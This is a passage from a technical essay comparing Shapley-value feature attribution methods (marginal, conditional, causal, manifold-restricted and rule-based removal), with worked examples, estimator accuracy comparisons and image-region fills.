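| Employment | 0.747923 | 0.747923 |
| Moving house | 0.690734 | 0.690735 |
| Travel time | 0.790512 | 0.790512 |

*Model Monitoring* concludes that marginal and conditional scores may differ for individuals but that the differences largely vanish across whole distributions. The evidence for this is thin, because both the model and the inspector were linear. For a linear model, marginal scores are a linear function of the features, and so are conditional scores as the SHAP package estimates them. If we can recover the features from each set of scores, a linear inspector can make the same guesses from either set, however much the scores differ.

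The inspector's coefficients on the income task are more informative. They also agreed almost exactly (0.34817 and 0.34819 for marital status, for example), except that the sign for hours worked changed, which looks like a misprint. If conditioning had moved much credit between features, the coefficients should have changed to compensate. So the two sets of scores were probably almost identical here, either because the features were weakly correlated or because the software's two settings did nearly the same thing.

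Marginal and conditional removal can give opposite audit results when a model ignores a listed feature. Suppose a model returns a person's income, the listed features are income and sex, and men and women have different average incomes. Marginal removal gives sex a score of zero for everyone. Conditional removal gives it half the difference between the average income for the person's sex and the overall average. All men then get one score and all women another, so an inspector could identify everyone's sex from the conditional scores even though the model never uses it. An inspector with the marginal scores could learn only what income reveals about sex. This situation didn't arise in the census comparison because race was not a listed feature there.

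### Several ways of being irrelevant

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, approach the question from the other end. Before asking how important a feature is, they ask what it would mean for it not to matter at all. They separate several meanings, which they call nulls:

- **Functional:** changing the feature never changes the model's output.
- **Marginal statistical:** the feature on its own carries no information about the outcome.
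- **Conditional statistical:** the feature adds no information once all the others are known.
- **Risk-based:** the best model of a given type predicts just as well without the feature.
- **Causal:** changing the feature in the real world doesn't change how the outcome is distributed.

A feature can easily be null in the conditional statistical sense without being functionally null. In one example, x_1 and x_2 are always equal, and both the outcome and the model's output are ½x_1 + ½x_2. Neither feature is functionally null, because changing either input changes the output. Yet each is null in the conditional statistical sense, because the other already determines the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the two kinds of null coincide when the outcome is an exact function of the features, the other features don't fully determine the one in question, and some technical conditions hold.

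The example also shows that the phrase "true to the data" is imprecise. At (1,1), with features that average zero, conditional removal gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.5. So a feature that adds nothing to the others can still get half of the credit, because the Shapley value also counts the information the feature provides on its own. This may suit a biologist who wants to find every gene that carries a signal, but one who wants to know which measurements she can stop paying for should use a score that compares the full set of features with the set without that feature.

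Raskutti and colleagues state that the value function decides which kind of relevance a Shapley value measures, which supports Chen and colleagues' main claim. But their labels could mislead, because they class the expectation with do(X_S = x_S) as causal and use the same formula to describe KernelSHAP, which changes only the model's inputs and nothing in the world. KernelSHAP always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores, even if that feature causes the outcome.

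They also applied twelve methods to 461 tumours, 362 ductal and 99 lobular, described by 300 molecular measurements. The protein beta-catenin ranked high under a method based on the model's gradients, because the predicted probability changed sharply with it, but a test detected no information in it beyond what the other features provided. One microRNA showed the reverse pattern. A laboratory choosing molecules for its next experiment would pick different ones depending on the method.

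Some of this disagreement has other sources. The methods based on prediction error used a different classifier from the rest. The largest difference between the methods was whether they concentrated importance on a few features or spread it over many, which accounted for 80.1% of the variation in their scores. The contrast between gradients and added information accounted for 13.8%. The study shows that the choice of method matters, but it doesn't show that each method works well for its own question, because nobody knows the right answer for these tumours.

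### Is a score that is true to the data still about the model?

Conditional scores depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur in the data, so we could calculate them from a large enough table of past inputs and outputs without running the model. Marginal scores require outputs for spliced inputs, which the table may not contain.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) takes advantage of this to estimate feature scores from the data and predictions alone, for use when an auditor cannot query the model. It describes the results as true to the data "by necessity". It also claims to be the first method that works without access to the model, although averaging recorded outputs over matching rows doesn't need access either.

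Scores of this kind show which facts about a person let us predict the model's output. A regulator who sees only a lender's decisions can use such scores to learn that postcodes largely predict who will be refused, but she can't use them to learn whether the program reads the postcode or something correlated with it.

"True to the model" is not a pure category either, since marginal scores also depend on the population that supplies the replacement values.

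Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most uses of explainable AI, because the goal is usually to explain the model itself. They say the choice depends on the application, but a single application can raise both questions. The refused applicant wants to know what the bank's program would do if her entries changed, while the bank's compliance officer may want to know whether its decisions reveal an applicant's ethnicity.

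## Are there definitions between the two?

Heskes and colleagues agree with Janzing and colleagues that keeping a feature should mean setting it. But in *Causal Shapley Values* they set the feature in the world rather than in the program's input, so making a patient more ill can also change her treatment.

### Letting effects spread

The value function of causal removal is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ],

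where the do-operator now acts on real-world features. We set the kept features, let the removed features respond, and average the model's output over the values they then take.

Suppose severity, X_1, causes treatment, X_2. Setting severity changes treatment, so P(X_2 | do(x_1)) = P(X_2 | x_1), but setting treatment does not change severity, so P(X_1 | do(x_2)) = P(X_1). Causal removal therefore matches conditional removal when we keep only severity, and marginal removal when we keep only treatment.

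In the earlier model of the risk of death, half of patients are severely ill and 90% get the treatment that matches their severity. For a severely ill patient on intensive treatment, the model predicts a risk of 0.8, compared with an average of 0.5.

| Removal | v({severity}) | v({treatment}) | Score of severity | Score of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
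| Conditional | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Causal | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Conditional removal gives the treatment a positive score, although intensive treatment lowers the model's estimate. Causal removal gives it a negative score, because treating a patient intensively doesn't make her more ill.

Heskes and colleagues also split each score into two parts. When a feature joins the kept set, its *direct effect* is the change in the average output if the remaining features keep the distribution they had. Its *indirect effect* is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. If severity joins first, the average output rises from 0.5 to 0.85, a direct effect of 0.35. Severe illness then brings more intensive treatment, which lowers the average output to 0.81, an indirect effect of −0.04. If severity joins second, no features remain, so it has only a direct effect, again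 0.35. Averaged over the two orders, severity has a direct effect of 0.35 and an indirect effect of −0.02. The treatment's score of −0.03 is all direct. Marginal removal has no indirect effects because the removed features always keep the same distribution.

A feature that the model ignores can therefore get credit under causal removal, but only if it influences a feature that the model uses. Heskes and colleagues show this with the model f = βx_2, where both features average zero and the expected value of X_2 given x_1 is αx_1. As in Rozenfeld's linear model, conditional removal gives the unused X_1 a score of ½αβx_1, whatever the reason for the correlation. Causal removal gives the same score if X_1 causes X_2 or if each influences the other. If X_2 causes X_1, or a third factor causes both, X_1 gets zero. All four causal structures can produce the same data, so choosing the right one requires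 knowledge from outside the data.

Their main experiment used bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained a tree-based model on seven features describing the long-term trend, the season and the weather, and assumed that season affects weather. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores were nearly the same for both days, with most of the credit going to temperature. The causal scores split the credit between season and temperature and differed between the days, since 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

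Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation more natural and cite psychological research in which people compare an event with what is normal in its context. They did not test this on users. The marginal explanation isn't wrong about the program, because the program relied mainly on a temperature that hardly differed between the two days.

### What a causal graph costs

Causal removal requires knowing which features influence which. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a complete graph over m features requires knowing the causal order of about m²/2 pairs. For 1,000 genes, that is half a million pairs. Even with a complete graph, unmeasured common causes can make it impossible to calculate the effect of an intervention from observed data.

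Heskes and colleagues require only a partial order. The user sorts the features into ordered groups, such as season before weather, and states whether the features in each group are correlated because of a common cause or because they influence each other. If all the features are in one group, a common cause gives marginal removal and mutual influence gives conditional removal. A user who can't tell which applies therefore still has to choose between marginal and conditional removal.

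In the hospital example, the wrong graph can reverse a conclusion. An analyst who believed that treatment causes severity would get 0.21 for severity and 0.09 for treatment, instead of 0.33 and −0.03. If she attributed their correlation to a common cause, she would get the marginal scores.

Cheng and colleagues also show that ordinary changes to a model's inputs can sometimes reveal causes without a graph of the features. This works if the model has learned the outcome's probabilities exactly, no relevant variable is missing, and no feature is an effect of the outcome. A feature is then a direct cause of the outcome if changing it while holding the others fixed changes the model's output on average. These conditions are strong, and because the method finds only direct causes, it can't replace causal removal for someone interested in indirect effects.

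### Restricting the order

Frye, Rowat and Feige had proposed another way to use causal knowledge a year earlier, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. They keep the conditional value function and change how the Shapley value averages over orders. Each order π gets a weight w(π), the weights add up to 1, and

φ_i = Σ over π of w(π) · ( v(features up to and including i) − v(features before i) ).

The ordinary Shapley value gives every ordering of the features the same weight. With unequal weights, the scores still add up to v(N) − v(∅), remain linear, and give zero to a feature that never changes v, but symmetry no longer holds in general. Frye, Rowat and Feige accept this because, when one feature completely determines another, a user may want to give the cause all the credit rather than split it equally.

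Their "distal" version uses only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. For the severely ill patient, severity comes first and gets 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, which leaves −0.01 for treatment. Their "proximate" version puts effects before causes, so treatment gets 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23 and severity gets 0.07. The model, the patient and the value function are the same, but the treatment's score goes from slightly negative to most of the total. An analyst who wanted the distal scores but had the causal direction backwards would report the proximate scores instead.

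They tried the distal version on a neural network that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The restricted orders put age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features, such as education, marital status and occupation. Sex scored fairly low when all orders counted equally, but it had the largest score with the restricted orders, at about 3% of the model's accuracy. The increase reflects how well sex predicts the later features, which the network uses. It doesn't show that the network relies heavily on the sex field itself.

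Another experiment reversed the order to test for discrimination. In simulated college admissions, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. Frye, Rowat and Feige put department before gender, so gender's score measured only what it added once the department was known. The score was close to zero. When they added unrecorded referrals that favoured men, gender's score was clearly nonzero.

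The audit gave the right answer in both cases, assuming that choosing a department is a fair reason for a difference in admissions. The score would still have been near zero if the college had pushed women towards the competitive department, so whoever decides which features go first has already decided much of the fairness question.

Restricting the order also gives some sums of scores a concrete meaning. Frye, Rowat and Feige classified one-second recordings of brain activity by whether a seizure was under way, with each of the 178 time steps as a feature. The sum of the scores up to a given step closely matched the accuracy of a separate model trained on only those steps. The scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. The early steps score higher because they come first and the later ones add little. The recordings are arbitrary snapshots, so there is nothing special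 about their beginnings.

This dependence on order makes the scores unstable, as Heskes and colleagues show with a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is 1. If the features are independent and each is 1 half the time, knowing either one alone leaves the expected output at ½, so only the second feature to join changes it. For an output of 1, each feature gets ¼ on average. Adding a causal link of zero strength from the first feature to the second leaves the data unchanged, but it changes the asymmetric scores to 0 for the first feature and ½ for the second. Causal removal with equal weights still gives ¼ to each.

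The asymmetric method also can't account for a common cause, because its value function is conditional. When two features share a cause but neither causes the other, the method has no order to impose and gives the ordinary conditional scores. A feature the model doesn't use then gets credit for its correlation with one the model does use.

Medical statisticians have nevertheless used it. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, study predictions of relapse-free survival for 845 colorectal cancer patients. Adding genetic data to clinical variables often improves such predictions very little. The genes may still matter, because they may act through the state of the disease, which is already among the clinical variables. The researchers therefore require genes G to come before disease state D. With one other feature C, that leaves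 three of the six orders: GDC, GCD and CGD.

Van de Wiel and colleagues add that restricting the order makes little sense with marginal removal, which ignores the dependence between genes and disease. For a linear model, the restriction would change nothing, because under marginal removal each feature contributes the same amount in every order.

### Keeping the inputs realistic

The off-manifold objection still applies to causal removal. When treatment is the only feature kept and its value is "intensive", half the resulting inputs describe mildly ill patients on intensive treatment, although few mildly ill patients receive it.

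*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* describes a repair that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2022, joint baseline Shapley values. They multiply the output by how common the input is:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R) · p(x_S, b_R),

where b is a fixed reference input and p is the density of the data. A random version averages over many reference inputs. If someone changes f where p is almost zero, the product hardly moves, unless the change is enormous. Yeh and colleagues make this precise by showing that if two models never differ by more than δ after weighting by p, their value functions differ by at most a fixed multiple of δ.

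The drawback is that the scores now explain f · p instead of f. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, who describe the repair, give an example. Let the two features be independent standard normal variables and let f = exp(x_1²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x_1²/2), which cancels f exactly, so f · p depends only on x_2. As a result, x_2 gets all the credit, even though x_1 is the only feature the model uses.

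Features can get nonzero scores even when the model ignores all of them. Suppose the hospital's model always returns 0.5. A severely ill patient on light treatment has probability 0.05, while a mildly ill reference patient on light treatment has probability 0.45. The product of output and probability is 0.225 for the reference and 0.025 for the patient, so severity gets −0.2. This score reflects only how much rarer the patient's combination is than the reference's. An error in the estimated density would also change the scores.

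Taufiq and colleagues use the density only to decide which inputs to allow. Their method, ManifoldShap, chooses a region Z that contains realistic inputs and defines

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ].

In practice we can draw replacements by marginal removal, discard the inputs that fall outside Z, and average the model's output over the rest. Changes to the model outside Z then have no effect on the scores. Z might contain every input whose density exceeds a threshold ε, or we might define it with a classifier trained to tell real inputs from altered ones. We don't need a causal graph if, like Janzing and colleagues, we intervene only on the program's inputs.

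In their first experiment, the true model returned x_1 and did not use x_2, which had a correlation of 0.85 with x_1. They then altered the model to give x_2 a large effect outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. For 500 inputs, they recorded how often each method ranked the unused x_2 first.

| Value function | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
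| Conditional | over 30% | more than ManifoldShap |
| Random joint baseline | about 20% | more than ManifoldShap |

So a change affecting one case in a thousand reversed most of the marginal rankings. ManifoldShap did much better, but its figure still rose from 4% to 10%. With an exact region it should not have risen, because the two models agree everywhere inside the region. The rise suggests that errors in estimating the region or in sampling allowed some of the altered behaviour to affect the results.

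A second experiment used data on 6,172 criminal defendants and on crime in US communities. The classifiers relied only on race for realistic inputs but, to hide this bias, used two irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones. Taufiq and colleagues made those columns correlate with race, which caused conditional removal to credit them too. Marginal removal, conditional removal and the random joint baseline all ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most people and never ranked an irrelevant column first.

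This test favours the defence, because the attack and the defence used the same estimate of the realistic region. A real auditor wouldn't know which region a dishonest developer had used. The disguise can't affect the scores if the auditor's region lies inside the developer's, but it can wherever the auditor's region extends further.

An auditor could choose a small region to be safe, but this again gives credit to features the model doesn't use. In the earlier example of two tests that always agree, if the region Z excludes conflicting results, ManifoldShap is the same as conditional removal, and the test the model ignores gets half the credit. In the hospital example, the score depends heavily on the threshold ε. With ε below 0.05, Z includes every kind of patient, and our severely ill patient's treatment gets its marginal score of −0.05. With ε just above 0.05, Z excludes the 10% of patients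 whose treatment doesn't match their severity, and the treatment's score jumps to 0.15. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between resisting manipulation and measuring the effect of each input, but the definition doesn't include a rule for choosing ε.

### Filling in values by rule

Some impossible inputs break an explicit rule, so we can find them without estimating a density. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, look for such rules in the database that the training data came from. In their example, a loan model uses an applicant's age and life stage, and each age belongs to exactly one life stage. Marginal removal can produce a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". RelShap fills in "middle" whenever it keeps an age of 35. For one rejected applicant, the score for life stage fell from 0.23 under KernelSHAP to zero under RelShap, and age became the most important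 feature.

RelShap needs a list of rules, which it takes from the database's design, the query that built the training table, and patterns in the data. Users can inspect the list before applying it. RelShap doesn't need a causal graph or a density estimate. Where there are no rules, it uses marginal removal.

Lee and colleagues describe two different methods for cases where one feature determines another but not the reverse. Suppose X_1 is a whole number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, and X_2 is half of X_1, rounded up. If we keep only X_2 = 4, their definition allows only replacements that obey this rule, so X_1 must be 7 or 8. Their worked example in an appendix instead draws X_1 from all eight numbers, which permits impossible pairs such as (1, 4). For a model that returns X_1, at the input (8, 4), the definition gives scores of 2 for X_1 and 1.5 for X_2, the same as conditional removal.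 The worked example gives 3.5 and 0, the same as causal removal if X_1 causes X_2. Anyone using RelShap would need to know which version the software follows.

Their main test resembles the one by Taufiq and colleagues. It uses a model that returns 1 if an applicant is over 50, plus a penalty that depends on life stage whenever age and life stage conflict. Real applicants never trigger the penalty. Age and life stage conflicted in 31.8% of the feature sets that KernelSHAP evaluated, compared with 4.8% for an estimated version of conditional removal, 5.1% for ManifoldShap and none for RelShap. RelShap always ranked age first. The other methods ranked life stage first for some applicants, and KernelSHAP did so more often as the penalty grew.

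The test penalized only violations of a rule that RelShap already had, so the result shows only that RelShap enforces that rule. Exact conditional removal would also have had no violations, but RelShap avoids them without having to estimate a distribution, which is its advantage. On nine other datasets, RelShap's rankings usually differed from the standard ones by more than chance would explain. Without a known right answer or a user study, this doesn't show that its rankings were better.

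The rules can also be wrong. In one mode, RelShap traces a value back to the original database record. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so keeping her age also fixes her employment and her total transactions, although age determines neither in general. Lee and colleagues warn that false rules found in small datasets will carry over into the explanations. In the hospital, severity and treatment match for 90% of patients, so there is no exact rule and RelShap should give the marginal scores. But a sample of 20 patients has a 12% chance of containing only matches. The software could then record a rule in both directions, and the treatment's score would change from −0.05 to about 0.15.

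## How is conditional removal computed, and how wrong can it be?

We could calculate exact conditional values for the clinic and the hospital because we made up the distributions. With real data we have to estimate the conditional values, and a poor estimate can be further from the true value than the marginal value is.

Marginal removal needs only a sample of rows, which can be reused for every input and every set S of kept features. Conditional removal needs the distribution of X_R given x_S, which depends on both S and the values x_S. With d features, there are 2^d − 2 choices of S besides the empty and full sets, which is 254 for eight features and 16,382 for fourteen.

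### Running out of matching rows

The obvious method is to average the model's output over the rows that match the kept values exactly. Suppose we have 10,000 rows and ten independent features, each with ten equally common values. If we keep one feature, about 1,000 rows match. Keeping two leaves about 100, three about 10, and four about one. With five, we expect to find a match only about one time in ten. Of the 1,024 possible sets of kept features, 638 contain five or more.

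As in the diabetes example, a row with a unique value matches only itself. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the model f = 10x_2, two independent standard normal features, and 100 rows, one of which is the outlier (5, 1). No other row has x_1 = 5, so exact matching gives v({1}) = f(5, 1) = 10, although the true value is 0. It also gives v({2}) = 10, and v(∅) is about 0, so each feature gets a score of 5. The model ignores x_1, and x_1 carries no information about x_2, so the score for x_1 should be 0 under both marginal and conditional removal, and the whole error comes from the estimation.

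### Estimating the distribution

Aas and colleagues accept approximate matches, weighting rows by how close their kept values are to x_S. Their procedure measures distance, adjusting for the features' scales and correlations, and converts each distance into a weight with a bell-shaped curve. It then takes the weighted average of f(x_S, x_R) over the removed values x_R from the rows with the largest weights (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*). A nearest-neighbour version would give equal weight to a fixed number of rows and ignore the rest.

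These methods assume that rows with similar kept values have similar distributions of removed values. The width of the curve determines how similar the kept values must be for a row to count much. If the curve is too narrow, we again have too few rows. If it is very wide, all rows count equally, which is the same as marginal removal.

The Gaussian method assumes instead that all the features together follow a multivariate normal distribution. We estimate the means μ and the covariance matrix Σ once, and a formula then gives the distribution for every set S. The removed features are normal with

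mean μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S) and covariance Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR,

where Σ_RS holds the covariances between removed and kept features. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, keeping x_1 = 1 means drawing x_2 from a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and variance 0.19.

Many features, such as income, aren't normally distributed. The Gaussian copula method therefore converts each feature to a normal scale according to its rank, applies the formula there, and converts the draws back. Each feature can have any distribution, but the dependence between features must still have the normal form. This rules out, for example, two features that are closely linked at low values and only loosely linked at high ones.

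Generative methods make fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. One of them, ctree, fits a separate decision tree for each S. The tree groups rows by their kept values, and ctree draws the removed values from rows in the same leaf as the row being explained. This assumes that rows in a leaf are interchangeable. Another method, VAEAC, trains a neural network to fill in randomly hidden features, so a single network handles every S, but the accuracy of its draws depends on how well it was trained.

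### Predicting the output directly

A single surrogate g can predict the model's output from any set of kept features. In training, we take a row X, draw a set M of features to keep, hide the others, and penalise the squared difference between g's prediction and f(X).

Consider all the training cases in which M = S and the kept values are x_S. The surrogate sees the same input in all of them, so it must return a single number c. Its average squared error is

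E[ (f(X) − c)² | X_S = x_S, M = S ] = Var( f(X) | X_S = x_S, M = S ) + ( E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S, M = S ] − c )².

The variance doesn't depend on c, so the best choice is c = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S, M = S]. If we drew M without looking at X, knowing that M = S tells us nothing about the hidden features, and we can drop that condition. The best surrogate is therefore

g(x_S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

which is conditional removal. The result requires that every S can be drawn, that g is flexible enough, and that training finds the optimum.

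L2X and INVASE break the independence condition because both train a selector network that uses the whole input to choose which features to keep. Suppose the clinic's selector keeps the first test when the two tests agree and the second test when they conflict. If the surrogate receives only a positive first test, the second must be positive too, so the surrogate's best output is 1 instead of 0.9. If it receives only a positive second test, the tests must conflict, so its best output is 0, again instead of 0.9. Training encourages the selector to encode information about the removed features in its choices, because it rewards the selector for improving the surrogate's predictions.

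We can also fit a separate regression of f(X) on X_S for each S. The same derivation applies, but we don't need to draw sets. Covert and colleagues' "separate models" are trained to predict the true outcome Y instead of f(X).

A model trained from the start with some inputs hidden also learns from Y. If the hidden sets are independent of the data, its best output is E[Y | X_S = x_S]. This is conditional removal as long as the model outputs E[Y | X] on complete inputs. The method needs no second model, but it can't explain a model already trained without hiding inputs.

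### The shortcut in TreeSHAP

Path-dependent TreeSHAP estimates conditional removal using only the row counts stored in the tree. Zhao and colleagues point out that it replaces the condition X_S = x_S with a looser one. For example, suppose a tree splits patients at age 50 and then by blood pressure. To remove blood pressure for a 70-year-old, the method uses the blood pressures of everyone over 50, not just 70-year-olds.

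Covert and colleagues classify this rule as not consistent with any distribution, and a small change to the clinic example shows why. Suppose the model returns 1 when the two tests agree and 0 otherwise, and its tree splits on the first test and then, in both branches, on the second. If we keep only the second test, the algorithm gives each branch of the first split a weight of 0.5 and returns 0.5, whatever the second test's result. If we keep neither test, it returns 0.9. If the rule were consistent with a distribution, the output with neither test kept would be an average of the outputs for the second test's two possible results. Both of those outputs are 0.5, so the average would also be 0.5.

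Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal removal by default and still offer the path-dependent version. If a paper says only that it used TreeSHAP, readers can't tell which version it used. Users who want conditional values need other software, such as shapr, which includes many of the estimators described here.

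### Accuracy and computing time

Olsen and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated data with eight normally distributed features, for which they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. They used 1,000 training rows, explained 250 predictions, and varied the correlation between neighbouring features from 0 to 0.9. As expected, marginal removal was among the most accurate methods when the features were independent, but it was often the least accurate at high correlations.

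The Gaussian and copula methods generally did best on dependent features, but the simulated data satisfied their assumptions. When Olsen and colleagues used skewed data from a Burr distribution instead, a method that assumed this distribution did best, VAEAC was generally second, and the Gaussian method did worse than before. Linear regressions fitted separately for each S were the most accurate when the model being explained was linear, but did badly when it multiplied features together.

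Conditional removal can take about as long as marginal removal, or less. In one simulation, explaining 250 predictions took 36 minutes of processor time with marginal removal and 37 with the Gaussian method. Nearly all of that time was spent running the model 15,875,000 times (250 predictions × 254 feature sets × 250 draws). Projection pursuit regression, a flexible smooth method, took under two minutes to fit all 254 regressions and then explained every prediction in less than a second. The two neural-network surrogates took about 7.5 and 14 hours, almost all of it for training.

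The computation required grows quickly with the number of features. On census data with fourteen features, fitting separate regressions with boosted trees took 35 days of processor time. Training surrogates on every row with every possible set of features hidden would have needed 491 million rows, and the attempt ran out of memory.

### When the error exceeds the gap

Nobody knows the true conditional values for real data, but we can still rank the estimators. For an estimate v̂ of the conditional value function v,

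E[ (f(X) − v̂)² ] = E[ (v − v̂)² ] + E[ (f(X) − v)² ].

The left side can be measured because it compares v̂ with the model's actual output. The last term is unknown but the same for every method, so a lower score means v̂ is closer to v. Olsen and colleagues calculated this score, averaged over all sets S, on four datasets. The table shows some of the methods, and its abalone figures are for continuous features only.

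| | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of correlation | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.06 (continuous features) |
| Marginal removal | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Kernel-weighted rows | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate linear regressions | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
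| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Neural surrogate, Frye and colleagues' design | 1.244 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
| Neural surrogate, Olsen and colleagues' design | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

The row for marginal removal also shows how far apart the conditional and marginal definitions are, which Olsen and colleagues don't examine. In that row v̂ is the marginal value, so E[(v − v̂)²] is the average squared gap between the two definitions, apart from a little sampling noise. An estimator that scores worse than marginal removal therefore has an error larger than the gap.

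On the abalone and diabetes data, every estimator Olsen and colleagues tested beat marginal removal. On the wine data, the linear regressions were slightly worse than marginal removal and one neural surrogate was clearly worse. On the census data, both neural surrogates were worse. The unknown term there must lie between zero and roughly 0.026, the best score any method achieved, so the weaker surrogate's average squared error is about two to four times the squared gap. These results show that fitting a conditional estimator can leave us further from the conditional values than marginal removal, which ignores dependence. They don't show that surrogates are bad in general, because Olsen and colleagues didn't tune the neural surrogates on the real datasets.

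Zhao and colleagues separate two sources of error. *Structural bias* is error that would remain even with unlimited data, because the method makes a wrong assumption. *Observation bias* is error from having too few rows. If we treat marginal removal as an estimate of conditional removal, its structural bias is the gap between the two definitions, and it has little observation bias. A flexible surrogate reduces the structural bias but needs far more data.

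They measured this on hourly bicycle rentals and census incomes by comparing scores from smaller samples with scores from the full training data. The marginal scores stabilized at about 1,000 rows. The surrogate's scores were still changing at 10,000, especially on the census data. This comparison measures stability rather than accuracy, because it compares each method with itself on the full data.

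Rare values cause errors even in large datasets. Zhao and colleagues added a column of pure noise that was usually near 0 but near 10 in one row in a thousand, or about 15 rows in the bicycle data. For predictions where the noise was near 10, the surrogate gave it high importance, although it should have scored zero. Another test used two columns with the same information, weekly work time in hours and in minutes. Conditional removal should give them identical scores, but the surrogate's scores differed. Anyone can repeat this check by duplicating a column, without knowing the true scores.

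To gauge structural bias, Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real rows from artificial ones. It flagged as unrealistic 54% of the inputs that marginal removal produced on the bicycle data and 45% of those on the census data. These rates don't measure the error in the scores, which also depends on how the model responds to such inputs.

We can work out when the error exceeds the gap for a linear model with two standard normal features. By Rozenfeld's formula, the conditional and marginal scores of feature 1 differ by

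(ρ/2)( β_2 x_1 − β_1 x_2 ).

If the Gaussian method estimates the correlation as ρ̂ and gets everything else right, its error is

((ρ̂ − ρ)/2)( β_2 x_1 − β_1 x_2 ).

The error exceeds the gap when ρ̂ differs from ρ by more than |ρ|. With 100 rows, an estimate of a small correlation is typically off by about 0.1. If the true correlation is 0.05, the Gaussian method does worse than marginal removal in about 62% of samples. With 1,000 rows, this falls to about 11%. In simulations by Olsen and colleagues, marginal removal likewise became relatively more accurate with 100 training rows and less accurate with 5,000 or more.

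### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval would show how much of a conditional score might be sampling error. Gnasso constructs one for a global score, which divides the variance of the model's output among the features. The value function is

V(S) = −E[ (f(X) − v(S))² ],

where v(S) is the conditional expectation for each input. The method fits a Gaussian copula on part of the data, scores the remaining rows, and repeats this until every row has a score. The average score is the estimate, and the spread of the scores gives the width of the interval.

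In these experiments, v(S) is itself an average over 20 random draws. Squaring f(X) minus this average overstates the true squared difference by the variance of a single draw divided by 20. Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, subtracts each half's average from f(X), and multiplies the two results. The random errors in the halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With 500 rows and five independent features, Gnasso's intervals contained it in 91% to 96% of simulations, depending on the feature. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for those two fell to 73% and 68%, and larger samples didn't fix this. In another simulation, two features were closely linked mainly at low values, which a Gaussian copula can't represent, and coverage fell to 80% and 88%. The intervals are therefore least reliable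 for strongly dependent features, where the choice of definition matters most.

Even so, the estimates can be good enough to tell the definitions apart. Suppose the model is f = 2x_1 + x_3, and x_2, which the model doesn't use, has a correlation of 0.8 with x_1. The true conditional importance of x_2 is then 1.28, and its marginal importance is 0. Gnasso's conditional estimates averaged 1.25. The interval excluded zero in all 60 simulations but contained the true value in only 70% of them. Because the model doesn't use x_2, this example contradicts Gnasso's description of the scores as statements about the model's internal use of features.

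Gnasso also applied the method to models of concrete strength and California house prices, each with eight features. All sixteen features were statistically significant, but that doesn't show the models use them all. The housing features include counts of rooms, bedrooms, households and residents, which tend to rise together, so some of the housing intervals are probably too narrow.

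## What happens when the removed feature is part of an image?

An image classifier typically receives 224 × 224 pixels. Most explanations score regions rather than single pixels, such as the 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels that make up the image. Neighbouring regions strongly predict each other, so the removal rules can give very different scores, as they did on the handwritten digits.

### Ways to fill the hole

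| Way of erasing a region | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Black, grey or the average colour | Baseline removal |
| A random colour for each pixel | Draws from an invented distribution with independent pixels |
| Blur | Incomplete removal, because traces of the region remain |
| The same region of another image | Marginal removal |
| Inpainting, where a generative model paints the hole to suit its surroundings | An approximation to conditional removal |
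| Leaving the region out of a vision transformer's input | No fill, so the result depends on how the model handles short inputs |
| Telling an image editor to delete an object | A comparison with a chosen alternative |

If we remove several regions by marginal removal, we copy their replacements from one other image. Copying each replacement from a different image samples from the product of marginals instead.

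A fixed fill can't give credit to pixels of its own colour, which is why a fill of zero missed the blank pixels in the handwritten digits. If pixel i already has the fill's colour, keeping it and replacing it produce the same image. Therefore

v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S,

and the pixel's Shapley value is zero whatever the model does. Suppose a classifier reports sunglasses whenever the region over the eyes is black. With a black fill, that region gets no credit, although the model reads nothing else. With a white fill, it gets all the credit. Grey fill has the same problem with grey objects. Marginal removal averages over many fills, so a black pixel loses credit only to the extent that other images are also black at that spot.

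### A boat on the water

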